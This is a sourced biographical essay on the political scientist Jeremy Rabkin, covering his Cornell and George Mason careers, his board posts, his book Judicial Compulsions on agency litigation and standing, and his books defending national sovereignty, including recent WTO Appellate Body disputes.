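# Jeremy Rabkin's career and books, from Cornell's government department to Striking Power

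## Rabkin's training, teaching and public posts

Jeremy A. Rabkin is an American political scientist who worked on federal regulation and national sovereignty before turning to the law of war. He taught government at Cornell University from 1980 to 2007 and then law at George Mason University in Virginia, where he is now professor emeritus. People outside his field are most likely to come across his name through *Striking Power*, a 2017 book about how robots, cyber weapons and space weapons affect the rules of war. He wrote it with John Yoo, a Berkeley law professor who had worked in the Justice Department under President George W. Bush. Rabkin's first book, *Judicial Compulsions* (1989), dealt with courts and regulatory agencies, and several later ones defended national sovereignty against international institutions.

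Cornell's Department of Government is a political science department under an older name. Its members study how states and their institutions work, along with political thought and relations between countries. Rabkin's specialty there was public law, the law that governs what the state and its agencies may do, including constitutional and administrative law. It covers disputes over whether an agency had the power to issue a rule, for example, but not disputes over private contracts. American law schools teach public law, but political scientists have long studied it too, as part of how a country governs itself.

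Rabkin trained in political science. His current faculty page at Antonin Scalia Law School, *Jeremy Rabkin*, lists a BA from Cornell and a PhD from Harvard, but no law degree. That is normal in a government department but unusual in a law school, where nearly all the professors hold a law degree.

### The Cornell years

The U.S. Institute of Peace, a federal body on whose board Rabkin later sat, gives the fullest set of dates in *Jeremy A. Rabkin*: a Cornell BA in 1974, a Harvard doctorate with no year listed, and a position in Cornell's government department from 1980 until the spring of 2007. The Center for Individual Rights, a law firm whose board he has chaired, dates the doctorate to 1983 in its own *Jeremy A. Rabkin*. If 1983 is right, he taught at Cornell for about three years before he received the degree. The Center calls it a PhD in government and the Institute calls it one in political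 science, but the two descriptions don't really conflict, because Harvard's politics department is called Government.

The Center for Individual Rights describes Rabkin as an expert in regulation, bureaucracy, public law and the judiciary. That description fits *Judicial Compulsions* better than it fits his later years at Cornell, when, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace, he wrote mostly about the history of national sovereignty and why it still mattered.

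Rabkin was a conspicuous conservative on campus. In 2007 the Cornell Review, a conservative student paper, described him as the only registered Republican in the government department and as faculty adviser to the College Republicans. The paper admired him and had reason to play up his isolation, so the claim about his colleagues' registrations deserves some caution. In April 2006 he debated Steven Clymer, a Cornell law professor, over the National Security Agency's secret domestic surveillance program, which *New York Times* reporters had exposed. Clymer argued that the dispute was about protecting basic constitutional principles. *Profs Argue Legality* (2006), a student reporter's account in The Cornell Daily Sun, quotes Rabkin as saying, "If you're at war, you get to do tough things." He defended the program as a reasonable use of presidential power but did not insist that it was strictly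 legal.

Rabkin's teaching awards are harder to confirm than his reputation as a teacher. The Cornell Review credited him with the "Merrill Presidential Award for most influential professor" and reported that the *Ithaca Times*, a local weekly, named him best professor in 2002. The Review probably described the first honor slightly inaccurately. Cornell's Merrill Presidential Scholars program honors top graduating seniors, each of whom names the Cornell teacher who influenced them most. If the award refers to this program, one or more of those students chose Rabkin, which is a compliment but not a prize the university awards to a single professor. His law school's current biography mentions neither honor.

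### Leaving Cornell

Rabkin resigned from Cornell in March 2007. The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) reported on 15 March that he would finish teaching that semester and leave on 1 July for a post in international law at George Mason. The Cornell Review published a lament about his resignation the same day.

Rabkin explained his departure in an interview with Andy Guess, a former editor of the *Sun*, on the alumni blog MetaEzra. The Cornell Review, a conservative paper, then reprinted a passage as *Rabkin's Departure*. In it, Rabkin recalled telling his department chair, Val Bunce, that he had an offer from George Mason. She said he could have an exit interview to discuss his feelings about Cornell. According to Rabkin, she did not suggest asking the administration for a counter-offer, which he called the usual thing to do, or ask him to wait and see what Cornell might propose. He waited about five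 weeks and heard from neither Bunce nor anyone else. He complained that Cornell never even asked about George Mason's terms.

That account gives only one side, and it appeared in a paper that regarded Rabkin's departure as a loss to the conservative cause at Cornell. The reprinted passage includes no reply from Bunce. The Cornell Daily Sun cites only one person from the department, its manager, Judy Vergilio, who called the move unfortunate for Cornell but did not explain it.

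Rabkin's account of an offer, a conversation with the chair and then five weeks of silence is specific enough to be believable, but the reason for the silence is less clear. His complaint in the passage is about how a university ought to treat a senior professor with an offer in hand. He does not claim that a liberal department was happy to lose its Republican, though a sympathetic reader of the *Review* might conclude that. The chair might instead have thought the department could not match the offer, since law schools generally pay better than politics departments, or assumed that Rabkin had already decided to leave. The passage opens with the words "On the other side is this", so Rabkin had evidently just been weighing something else, and the *Review* reprinted only the grievance.

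### George Mason and retirement

Rabkin joined what was then the George Mason School of Law, the name used in older biographies. It was renamed in 2016 after the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. Antonin Scalia Law School dates his arrival to June 2007 and lists five subjects that he taught there. Administrative law, constitutional history and statutory interpretation (how judges work out what an act of the legislature means) continued his Cornell specialty. The other two were international law and the law of armed conflict, which governs how states may use force once fighting has begun, including whom and what they may attack. *Striking Power* belongs to that last subject. An older biography, George Mason University's *Jeremy A. Rabkin*, adds foreign relations law, which concerns how a country's constitution divides power over treaties, diplomacy and war. He also taught at the Legal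 Studies Institute of the Fund for American Studies (TFAS), an educational nonprofit in Washington.

Rabkin, who has no law degree, spent the last part of his career training lawyers. Cornell had hired him as a scholar of American government, but George Mason hired him to teach international law, according to the *Sun*. Princeton University Press had published his *Law Without Nations?* two years earlier.

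No public biography gives the date of Rabkin's retirement, but he had retired by April 2024, when the Federalist Society, a lawyers' organization that often hosts his talks, described him as professor emeritus in *Jeremy Rabkin*. *Jeremy A. Rabkin*, a page from the Claremont Review of Books, the conservative quarterly for which he has long reviewed books, describes him as "recently retired". His essays for the quarterly have moved in the same direction as his teaching. They include reviews of a book on equality under the Fourteenth Amendment, a history of the idea of world government, a study of the Nuremberg military tribunals, and *Point of Attack*, a book on preventive war by John Yoo, his later co-author.

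### The U.S. Institute of Peace

Rabkin also received a federal appointment to the U.S. Institute of Peace in the month of the resignation. Congress created and funds the institute, which is nonpartisan and independent of the executive departments. When one of its own executives joined the institute's board, the International Republican Institute described the U.S. Institute of Peace's task as helping to prevent and resolve violent conflicts, promote stability and development after them, and build the skills and knowledge that peacebuilding needs.

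The president nominates the directors from outside government and the Senate confirms them, normally for four years. Terms are attached to seats, so a new director may first serve out the rest of a predecessor's term. Two later nominees, Judith Ansley and John Lancaster, each needed two nominations, one for the few months left in an existing term and another for a full four years. The Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions sent their names to the full chamber in May 2011, according to Congressional Record's *Executive Reports of Committees* (2011), and the Senate approved both eight days later.

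On 9 March 2007 The White House (2007) announced that President Bush intended to nominate Rabkin to the board of the U.S. Institute of Peace for the rest of a term ending on 19 January 2009. The White House's *Nominations and Withdrawal Sent to the Senate* (2007) records the formal nomination three days later, for the seat of Barbara Snelling, whose term had expired. *Bush nominates Rabkin to USIP* (2007), from JTA, a news agency that covers Jewish affairs, described him as a conservative scholar, an outspoken opponent of the International Court of Justice (the United Nations court that hears disputes between states) and an advocate of school vouchers to finance Jewish education. The Institute's stated goals do not commit its directors to a view on international courts, so a president who shared Rabkin's doubts had no reason to avoid him, even if he may look like a strange pick for a peace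 institute. On 6 June the Institute's *Senate Confirms New USIP Board Members* (2007) announced that the Senate had approved Rabkin and five others, which left him about nineteen months to serve.

His term ended the day before Barack Obama took office, but he stayed on the board for years. How he did so is less clear than his biographies suggest. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Jeremy A. Rabkin*, Obama appointed him to a second term and the Senate reconfirmed him in 2011. TFAS, which gets his middle initial wrong, makes the same claim in almost the same words, so the two are probably not independent sources.

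Senate records do not support the 2011 date. United States Senate's *Nominations Confirmed (Civilian)* (2012) covers the Congress that opened in January 2011, up to 22 September 2012. It lists three new directors of the Institute, Ansley, Lancaster and the former diplomat Eric Edelman, but not Rabkin. Two biographies from his university, *Jeremy A. Rabkin* from George Mason University's center on the administrative state and the one that names *Striking Power*, attribute his second term to Obama but mention no vote in 2011. The reappointment is therefore plausible, based on the university's account, but 2011 is the wrong year for a Senate vote. A vote in the previous Congress, before the end of 2010, would reconcile most of this. So would a less formal arrangement, since members of federal boards often stay on after their terms expire until a successor arrives.

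Rabkin was a long-serving director of the U.S. Institute of Peace, which still listed him as a board member in the autumn of 2012. A George Mason University biography also describes him as a current director. It dates from 2017 or later, since it names *Striking Power* as his latest book. If the university had kept that page up to date, he served for at least ten years, longer than his short first term and one full term combined.

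Rabkin appears to have left the Institute's board before the Trump administration dismissed most of its members in March 2025. The Federalist Society was already describing him as a former member by April 2024, and Antonin Scalia Law School now does the same. The exact date of his departure is not public.

### Other boards

Rabkin's longest-lasting outside post seems to be at the Center for Individual Rights, a conservative and libertarian public interest law firm in Washington. It is a nonprofit that takes cases for the principle at stake rather than the fee. Its best-known clients are the rejected applicants who sued the University of Michigan over its use of race in admissions, in cases the Supreme Court decided in 2003. The Center lists Rabkin as chairman, but on a page that still describes him as a working professor. The law school's current biography calls him only a board member, which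 is the safer description today. The post is in slight tension with his book *Judicial Compulsions*, which criticizes lawsuits by advocacy groups, although the Michigan plaintiffs were individuals complaining of their own rejections.

Rabkin sat on the board of academic advisers of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favors free markets and a strong defense. Antonin Scalia Law School now lists that post as a former one. Lawfare's *Jeremy Rabkin* also places him on the advisory board of an AEI project on internet strategy, an early sign of his interest in the online world after books about agencies and treaties. The U.S. Institute of Peace lists him on the advisory board of the *Harvard Journal of Law and Public Policy*, a student-edited law review with a conservative and libertarian bent.

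The Federalist Society is a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers and law students that holds debates and talks through chapters at law schools and in cities. The Cornell Review called Rabkin a member of its "Executive Committee" in 2007. Each of the Society's many practice groups has such a committee, so he probably helped run the section for a particular field of law rather than the whole organization. The Society itself lists him only as someone who has taken part in its events, with a standing notice that a listing implies no other relationship. The events are recent and mostly concern war, including self-defense and international law in Gaza, tribunals for atrocities in Ukraine, and a 2025 forum on how Russia fights. The student chapter at Cornell Law School also brought him back to Ithaca for a talk on the failure of international institutions in the Ukraine war.

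## Judicial Compulsions and the case against lawsuits by advocacy groups

Basic Books published Rabkin's *Judicial Compulsions: How Public Law Distorts Public Policy* in 1989, nine years after he started at Cornell. The book is about who should be able to sue a federal agency. It deals with a kind of lawsuit that had become common since the 1960s, in which an environmental, consumer or civil rights group asks a judge to make an agency enforce the law more strictly against somebody else.

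An advocacy group's suit against an agency depends on judicial review, the power of courts to decide whether an agency has acted lawfully and to correct it if it hasn't, and on standing, the requirement that a person who sues must have suffered an injury of their own that a court can remedy. A factory owner fined by an agency has clearly suffered such an injury, but it is much less clear that a conservation group suffers one when the agency leaves the factory alone.

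American courts became friendlier to advocacy groups around 1970. Nelson (2019), in *"Standing" and Remedial Rights in Administrative Law*, traces the modern rules to the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp. The Court told judges to ask whether the agency's action had caused the plaintiff an "injury in fact", and whether the plaintiff's interest was arguably one that the relevant law protected or regulated. In Sierra Club v. Morton (1972), the Court added that an organization could sue for its injured members even if it had lost nothing itself. The Sierra Club still lost that case, mainly because it had not alleged any harm to its members, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Organizational Standing* (1979). Other groups could easily avoid that mistake. The political scientist Karen Orren observed that the looser rules let consumer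 and environmental groups fight business decisions by challenging the government approvals behind them. She thought this evened out social power, while Rabkin thought it took power away from elected officials.

### How a policy preference becomes a right

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, quoted the core of Rabkin's argument in "The Politics of Legal Rights," a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The argument starts with a group that wants an agency to do more, such as ban a pesticide, and claims that a statute already requires it. If a judge finds that reading persuasive, he feels bound to order the agency to follow it, which is the compulsion in the book's title. The agency then has to put the judge's order ahead of work that its own officials considered more urgent. The group's opinion about pesticides, which other citizens might reasonably reject, has become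 a legal right.

Rabkin worries mainly about accountability. An agency that must satisfy the people suing it has less room to satisfy the president or Congress, and voters cannot remove a plaintiff. He also doubts that the plaintiffs speak for the people they claim to represent. One example in Wildavsky's review is a liberal church that sues to stop a television station from renewing its license, because the church thinks the station has served black viewers badly. Those viewers did not choose the church to represent them. Some may like the station, and most have probably never heard of the lawsuit.

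In *Judicial Compulsions*, Rabkin argues that the benefits of regulation are not rights at all, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book (*Judicial Compulsions*, 1989). His argument answers a defense of the courts that Rabkin (1983) had described with evident skepticism in *The judiciary in the administrative state*. On that view, courts had more to do simply because people expected more from government. Franklin Roosevelt had promised "a second Bill of Rights", including rights to a job, a decent home and medical care, and it might seem natural for judges to enforce these as they had always enforced rights to liberty and property.

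Rabkin argues that courts should go back to hearing only claims by individual persons, and only traditional ones, such as claims to liberty or property. A company could still contest a fine, because a fine takes its money, but an advocacy group could not sue to make an agency fine more companies.

### The Office for Civil Rights in court

The book has case studies of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the laws against discrimination in schools and colleges that receive federal money. Rabkin had already written about the Office for Civil Rights in a chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), edited by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson had sent some of his students to study agencies firsthand, largely to test the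 theory that special interests "capture" their regulators. Rabkin, then working on his Harvard doctorate, was presumably one of them.

Rabkin returned to the agency in 1984 with *Captive of the Court*, an article for AEI's magazine *Regulation*. He complained that political scientists who loved to expose capture by business had shown no interest in an agency that civil rights lawyers had captured through a lawsuit. The 1980 chapter therefore looks like the start of the book's civil rights case study, though not necessarily of the whole book, since the other two case studies concern agencies that the chapter did not cover.

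The NAACP Legal Defense Fund filed the lawsuit, Adams v. Richardson, in October 1970 for a group of black pupils and students. The first plaintiff listed was Kenneth Adams, from a public school in Mississippi. Elliot Richardson was secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, the department that then contained the Office for Civil Rights. Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the department could cut off federal money to schools that refused to stop discriminating. The plaintiffs said it had almost stopped doing so.

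Judge John Pratt agreed with the plaintiffs in 1972. The next year he gave the agency sixty days to start proceedings against 116 school districts unless they came to terms, and sixty days to decide whether another 85 were breaking the law. Title VI contains no such deadlines. According to Rabkin, Pratt took them from the plaintiffs' lawyer, Joseph Rauh, who had estimated what would be reasonable. Rabkin also objected that neither Pratt nor the appeals court explained why Adams had standing. If his own school was breaking the law, Adams could have sued its district, and an order about hundreds of other districts might have done nothing for him.

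The deadlines produced few funding cutoffs. A year later the agency had begun formal proceedings against just one of the districts. It had started almost 150 proceedings a year between 1967 and 1970, but averaged fewer than twelve a year between 1973 and 1978.

In 1975 Pratt went further and set a timetable for every complaint of racial discrimination in a southern school district. The agency had ninety days to investigate, ninety more to negotiate and thirty to begin enforcement. Soon its southern offices had only 14 percent of their staff time left for anything else, and they began turning away Mexican American families whose complaints concerned language rather than race. Those families and women's groups joined the lawsuit to get a share of the agency's attention, and the National Federation of the Blind later asked to join. The agency promised all of them more than it could deliver.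 By 1977 it was missing its deadlines on 64 percent of complaints under Title VI and 69 percent of those about sex discrimination. In 1981 the women's groups asked Pratt to jail or fine the agency's senior officials, but he declined.

This is good evidence for the part of Rabkin's argument about priorities. Internal studies had repeatedly found that the agency got more from investigations it chose itself than from individual complaints, but the court orders pushed it toward the complaints. In *Regulating Education*, Melnick (2023) reports that the office still spends most of its resources on complaints, a task its statutes do not mention, and he attributes this to Adams. The office had about 550 employees and received nearly 19,000 complaints in a single year. But Pratt's deadlines ended in 1987, so a court order cannot be the only reason the agency still works this way.

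The lawsuit's overall damage is harder to judge. Rabkin thought the agency had overreached from its first southern cases, opening investigations it could not finish and making threats it could not carry out. It might have struggled with its growing workload under a different judge or without the lawsuit. His best comparison is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, another badly run civil rights agency, which improved markedly in the late 1970s without a lawsuit of this kind. But this is only one agency, and it did a different job.

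Rabkin is less convincing about how the case began. He calls the charge that the Nixon administration had abandoned enforcement "substantially untrue", and the record on schools supports him. The share of black students in the South who attended substantially all-black schools fell from 68 percent in 1968 to 9.2 percent in 1971. In higher education, however, the department had itself identified ten states that ran segregated systems. Some ignored its requests for a desegregation plan and others sent inadequate ones, but it kept funding them all, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Adams v. Richardson*. The administration claimed absolute discretion to rely on voluntary compliance. In 1973 the appeals court found that doing so without any threat of sanctions was "untenable in light of the plain language of the statute".

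Even here, Rabkin had a point about representation. An association of black colleges asked the appeals court to drop the higher education part of the case because full integration might end their institutions. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who claimed to act for black students everywhere, wanted integration to go ahead.

The Adams case continued after Rabkin first published his complaint about it. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in Allen v. Wright that black parents had no standing to sue to make the tax authorities get tougher with racially discriminatory private schools. The appeals court told Pratt to reconsider Adams in light of that ruling, and he dismissed the case in December 1987. *17-Year Class Action Against E.D. Dismissed* (Mirga, 1988) quotes his reasoning that the plaintiffs no longer claimed officials had abandoned their duties, only that officials did not always act as promptly "as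 plaintiffs would like".

In July 1989, a month after the book came out, the appeals court reversed the trial judge and held that the plaintiffs did have standing. But it ended the lawsuit in June 1990 with *Women's Equity Action League v. Cavazos*. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court three years later, wrote in that opinion that the case had turned the trial court into a "nationwide overseer or pacer" of enforcement. She found nothing in the Constitution or the statutes the plaintiffs relied on that entitled them to continuous, across-the-board supervision of the agency. Rabkin got the result he wanted, but the court based it on the lack of a legal right to such supervision rather than on standing.

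### Reviews and a companion volume

Wildavsky's review was largely favorable. He particularly liked how Rabkin raised ordinary politics "from a vulgar necessity to an essential principle", since citizens who argue with each other and compromise are more likely to accept the result than citizens who receive it from a judge. He also warned that few readers would share all of Rabkin's opinions about the branches of government, and noted that Rabkin, like the courts he criticized, had his own view of how the constitutional system should work.

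The Publishers Weekly reviewer was less enthusiastic, writing that the book often read like "a sophisticated apology for deregulation" and that the case studies were open to very different interpretations. The charge is partly fair, because Rabkin's rule would still let a company go to court to resist regulation but would not let the people it protects do so to demand it. But Rabkin complained that Adams left the Office for Civil Rights "less effective and less trusted" as a guardian of civil rights, which would be a strange objection from someone who simply wanted less enforcement.

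Political scientists reviewed the book as part of a wider debate about judges and policy. *Politics, Law & the Public Interest*, a review essay by Detlefsen (1989) in *Polity*, covered it alongside a study of regulatory change at two agencies and Abigail Thernstrom's book on minority voting rights. Lucius Barker's (1992) review, also titled *Judicial Compulsions*, covered it with a book on a Chicago housing desegregation case and a collection of essays on judicial lawmaking.

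Also in 1989, Rabkin and L. Gordon Crovitz, a journalist at the *Wall Street Journal*, edited *The Fettered Presidency*, a collection of essays for AEI on the legal constraints on the executive branch. It extends the concern of *Judicial Compulsions* with how courts constrain agencies to include the president and the constraints imposed by Congress.

### When an agency ignores the law

An awkward consequence of Rabkin's remedy is that nobody could sue an agency for neglecting a statute that protects everybody a little, such as a law on clean air, because nobody would have lost liberty or property in the traditional sense. The agency could then go on neglecting the statute.

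Sunstein (1992), in *What's Standing After Lujan?*, makes this objection against Antonin Scalia rather than Rabkin. Sunstein argues that a judge who orders an agency to do what a statute plainly requires is enforcing a decision elected legislators have already made. Rabkin would leave the matter to voters and Congress. But the people who benefit from clean air are numerous and hard to organize, while the industries that pay for it are often well organized and have access to officials. Congress wrote "citizen suit" provisions, which let any citizen go to court, into nearly every major environmental statute, partly to correct that imbalance.

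The strength of Rabkin's case depends largely on how definite the statute is. Title VI had no timetable, so Pratt adopted one from a plaintiff's lawyer, and Rabkin's view that the wrong people were running the agency is understandable. But some provisions of the Clean Water Act are so plain that, according to Sunstein, citizens who sue under it readily win. They gave notice of more than 800 such suits between 1984 and 1988, mostly against defendants other than the government. Rabkin answers that Congress should not hand its power to private advocates, but elected officials chose to do that, and his objection is hard to reconcile with his wish to leave policy to them.

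Sunstein concedes that Congress gives agencies difficult or even impossible tasks and too little money, and then enlists courts and citizens to make them comply. This is close to how Rabkin describes the Office for Civil Rights. Rabkin makes a strong case against judges who supervise an agency for years, but a much weaker one against a single order to perform a definite duty. Ginsburg's ruling stopped the supervision in Adams without closing the courts to everyone who lacks a claim to liberty or property.

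The Supreme Court has since moved some way toward Rabkin's position, but the position did not originate with him. Scalia (1983), then an appeals court judge, made a similar argument in *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element*, six years before *Judicial Compulsions*. He argued that people directly regulated by a law should always be able to challenge it, but that people who complain about an agency's failure to regulate someone else often should not. He accepted that some statutes would fade through neglect as a result, and called this "a good thing".

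Scalia wrote that distinction into law in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992). The case concerned a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from part of the Endangered Species Act. Two members of the conservation group had visited the habitats of threatened animals overseas and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The Court ruled that this was not a sufficient injury, and that Congress could not remove the injury requirement by giving every citizen a right to sue. Sunstein finds the overlap between the ruling and the 1983 article "sharp and clear". No evidence connects the ruling with Rabkin's book.

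Lujan also restricts standing much less than Rabkin proposed. A group's member who had a plane ticket to go and see the elephants might have had standing, even though missing that chance is hardly a loss of liberty or property. Sunstein expected most environmental groups to find a suitable member. The Court has also moved in the other direction, as in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), when it let a state sue the Environmental Protection Agency for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars.

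In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the advocacy groups were conservative. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to ease access to the abortion drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, because they neither took nor prescribed the drug and wanted the agency to restrict other people. It also held that the associations could not create an injury by spending their own money to oppose the agency. The plaintiffs argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that this would not give them standing even if true, and that they could take their objections to the president, Congress and their fellow voters.

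## The books on national sovereignty, 1998 to 2005

*Judicial Compulsions* was about judges and advocacy groups who took decisions away from elected officials in Washington. In three later books, Rabkin complained that treaties, international courts and United Nations committees could similarly take decisions away from a whole country.

The earliest book, *Why Sovereignty Matters*, is a short work that AEI published in 1998. Just after it appeared, Rabkin applied its ideas to three recent cases in *International Law vs. the American Constitution*, an essay in The National Interest. British police had arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, so that a Spanish magistrate could try him, and Chile's elected government had protested. A United Nations heritage committee had condemned Australia for allowing a uranium mine near a national park. The US Supreme Court had halted Texas's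 execution of a Canadian murderer, whose lawyers complained that the state had not told Canadian officials about his arrest until 1991, long after his conviction. Advocacy groups had pushed for all three interventions. Rabkin thought that in Australia and Texas they were using international bodies to win arguments they had lost at home.

Two new treaties worried him more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed rich countries to cutting their greenhouse gas emissions. The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. President Clinton signed both, but the Senate never ratified either, and President Bush rejected them.

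Rabkin's *The Case for Sovereignty* (2004), also from AEI, came out a year after the invasion of Iraq. Mazel, in *Arguing from the Constitution* (2006), calls it an elaboration of the 1998 work. It adds chapters on security, human rights and trade, and defends America's right to go to war without the UN Security Council approval that France and Germany had insisted on. Rabkin also argues that most countries outside Europe would be better off in a world of independent states, hence the subtitle, *Why the World Should Welcome American Independence*. Adam Wolfson, in the Washington Examiner's *A Sovereign Nation?* (2004), thought Rabkin had written the book more for citizens than for scholars.

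Rabkin's *Law Without Nations?* (2005), from Princeton University Press, is the scholarly version of his case for sovereignty. It traces theories of sovereignty from the sixteenth century through the American founding, and contrasts the United States with the European Union at length. His law journal article *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* (2005) is a much shorter statement of the case.

### Law, force and consent

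Rabkin takes his definition of sovereignty from the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. A sovereign has authority to make and enforce law in a territory and answers to no higher human authority. Grotius believed that natural law bound sovereigns too, but he assumed that only other states could enforce it, by war if necessary.

Rabkin starts from the premise that only a government may lawfully imprison people or send troops against them, so every society needs a way to settle who gives those orders. Where nobody can settle it, warlords take over. Thomas Hobbes concluded that almost any government was better than anarchy. John Locke replied that some governments are bad enough to justify risking anarchy to remove them, and that a government with constitutional limits is least likely to provoke a rebellion. Rabkin sides with Locke, arguing that people put up with laws they voted against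 because the government protects them, keeps within agreed limits and holds their neighbors to the same laws.

Rabkin sees no such bargain between peoples. The world has no legislature, and few people want to give the United Nations its own army. Citizens will risk their lives for their own country much more readily than for strangers. Governments also judge the same danger differently. When Germany invaded Poland in 1939, Britain and France declared war, while Belgium and the Netherlands stayed neutral until Germany invaded them too. Rabkin argues that a country that waits for an international consensus is trusting its safety to governments that have less to lose.

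Rabkin still sees some value in international law. States can make treaties that benefit all of them, and they have a reason to keep their promises because others may retaliate if they don't. This works reasonably well for trade, the safety of diplomats and the treatment of prisoners of war. It works badly for human rights, since no government will start mistreating its own citizens to punish another for mistreating its own. A dictator can therefore sign a human rights treaty and break it with little fear of retaliation.

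Rabkin's examples from history are better than his main contemporary one. In the 2005 article he asked what would happen if the world preferred to let a dictator with a record of aggression acquire weapons of mass destruction. He plainly meant Saddam Hussein, but American inspectors had reported in October 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons. A threatened country can be wrong about the threat, even though it cares more about its own safety than other countries do. Rabkin also defended the war on the narrower ground that Iraq had agreed in 1991 to prove that it had disarmed and had never done so. That argument supports the claim that Iraq broke the truce, but not the claim that Washington judged the danger better than Paris did.

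### Constitutional integrity

Rabkin's principle of "constitutional integrity" is that no treaty, foreign court or international organization may have authority over the US Constitution. The president and the Senate get their power to make treaties from the Constitution, so they cannot use that power to create an authority above it. The United States may cooperate as much as it likes, but it must always be able to refuse or withdraw.

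Treaties that conflict with American rights show the principle most clearly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to ban "propaganda for war", which the First Amendment protects. The Senate ratified the covenant but declined to accept that clause. According to Rabkin, the UN committee that monitors the covenant then claimed that a country could be bound by provisions it had declined if they had become customary international law. Customary rules bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and regard them as law. If American judges agreed with the committee, they could narrow free speech without a vote in Congress or an amendment to the Constitution.

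Rabkin applied the same reasoning to climate policy in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Sovereignty Implications of the Kyoto Protocol*, a talk he gave in 1999. He argued that American lawyers used to agree that treaties could deal only with a country's relations with other countries, whereas Kyoto would reach "how people drive their cars in Minnesota". They had also agreed that a treaty could not let an international body write new rules for Americans, but Kyoto's negotiators had left large questions, such as how much credit a country should get for planting forests, to bodies that did not yet exist. And only a ratified treaty or a very old and universal custom was supposed to bind the United States, yet Rabkin expected environmental groups to cite Kyoto against American companies in American courts whether or not the Senate ratified it.

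He was too confident about how settled these limits were. In the talk he said nobody used to dispute the rule about external affairs, but thirteen years later, in a book review for the Federalist Society's journal Engage, he wrote that if the treaty power has limits, "it is not easy to say what they are." He also seems to have changed his mind about one remedy. In 1999 he was inclined to support a constitutional amendment to stop treaties from giving Congress new powers, an idea Senator John Bricker of Ohio had proposed in the 1950s. By 2012 he found a similar proposal "quite odd", because the founders seem to have assumed that Congress could pass whatever laws a treaty required.

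American courts have been less willing to defer to international bodies than Rabkin feared. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), another case about a foreign prisoner and his consulate, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas courts, because Congress had not made it domestic law, and that the president could not order Texas to obey it. The ruling is close to what Rabkin wanted, and the Court reached it under the existing Constitution.

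### The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, was a harder case for Rabkin because he liked free trade. The WTO administers agreements in which members promise to limit tariffs and other trade barriers, and it settles their disputes. Under the earlier system, the losing country could keep a ruling from taking full legal effect, because every member had to accept it. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to block it, according to *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* (2017). The loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven people, whose decision was practically final.

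Rabkin observed in *Law Without Nations?* that the World Trade Organization was the only international institution that could condemn an American statute and get the government to change it. The WTO cannot repeal a statute. But if the losing country does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, and the exporters who suffer will ask their legislature to change the law. In 2004 Congress repealed a tax break for American exporters after the European Union imposed such tariffs.

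In the Kyoto talk, Rabkin said it was reasonable to accept an annoying WTO ruling for the sake of everything else the trading system provides. But he worried that the same reasoning would make it hard to refuse anything the WTO demanded, however far its demands spread. President Clinton wanted the organization to develop labor and environmental standards, and its Appellate Body had announced that it would refer to general principles of international law. A country might then have to change its labor or environmental laws to keep its access to foreign markets. Rabkin compared this to the Constitution's interstate commerce clause, which the Supreme Court has let Congress use to regulate almost anything.

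Scholars with no particular attachment to American sovereignty also noticed how much power governments had handed over. Picciotto (2005), in *The WTO's Appellate Body*, called the transfer "an unprecedented delegation of power to an international adjudicator".

Congress did not always comply with WTO rulings, though. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) shows the United States still filing status reports on two cases that it lost in 2000 and 2001. One concerns a copyright exemption that lets bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it, and the other, duties on Japanese steel. In both cases, officials were still promising to talk to Congress. Congress can evidently ignore a ruling for a quarter of a century, so the WTO had less power over American law than Rabkin's description suggests.

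The United States then disabled the appeals system. The first Trump administration blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body as members' terms ended, and Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy. *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the end of guaranteed binding rulings to 11 December 2019. All seven seats are now empty, so a country that loses can keep the ruling from ever taking effect by appealing it. This largely restores the veto that losers had before 1995. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean energy tax credits.

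Other governments keep trying to revive the Appellate Body. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies, according to the organization's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It was the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. Some members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead.

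American officials now defend the policy in terms much like Rabkin's. In April 2026 they called the limits on WTO rulings "vital to U.S. sovereignty" because the limits keep the country from being subject to rules that Congress has not approved. There is no evidence that they got the idea from him, and many of the rulings they complain about concern ordinary tariff disputes rather than labor or the environment. Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that the WTO agreements are often vague, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. They are, but this reply partly concedes Rabkin's point, because a judge who fills a gap in a treaty makes a rule that no legislature voted on.

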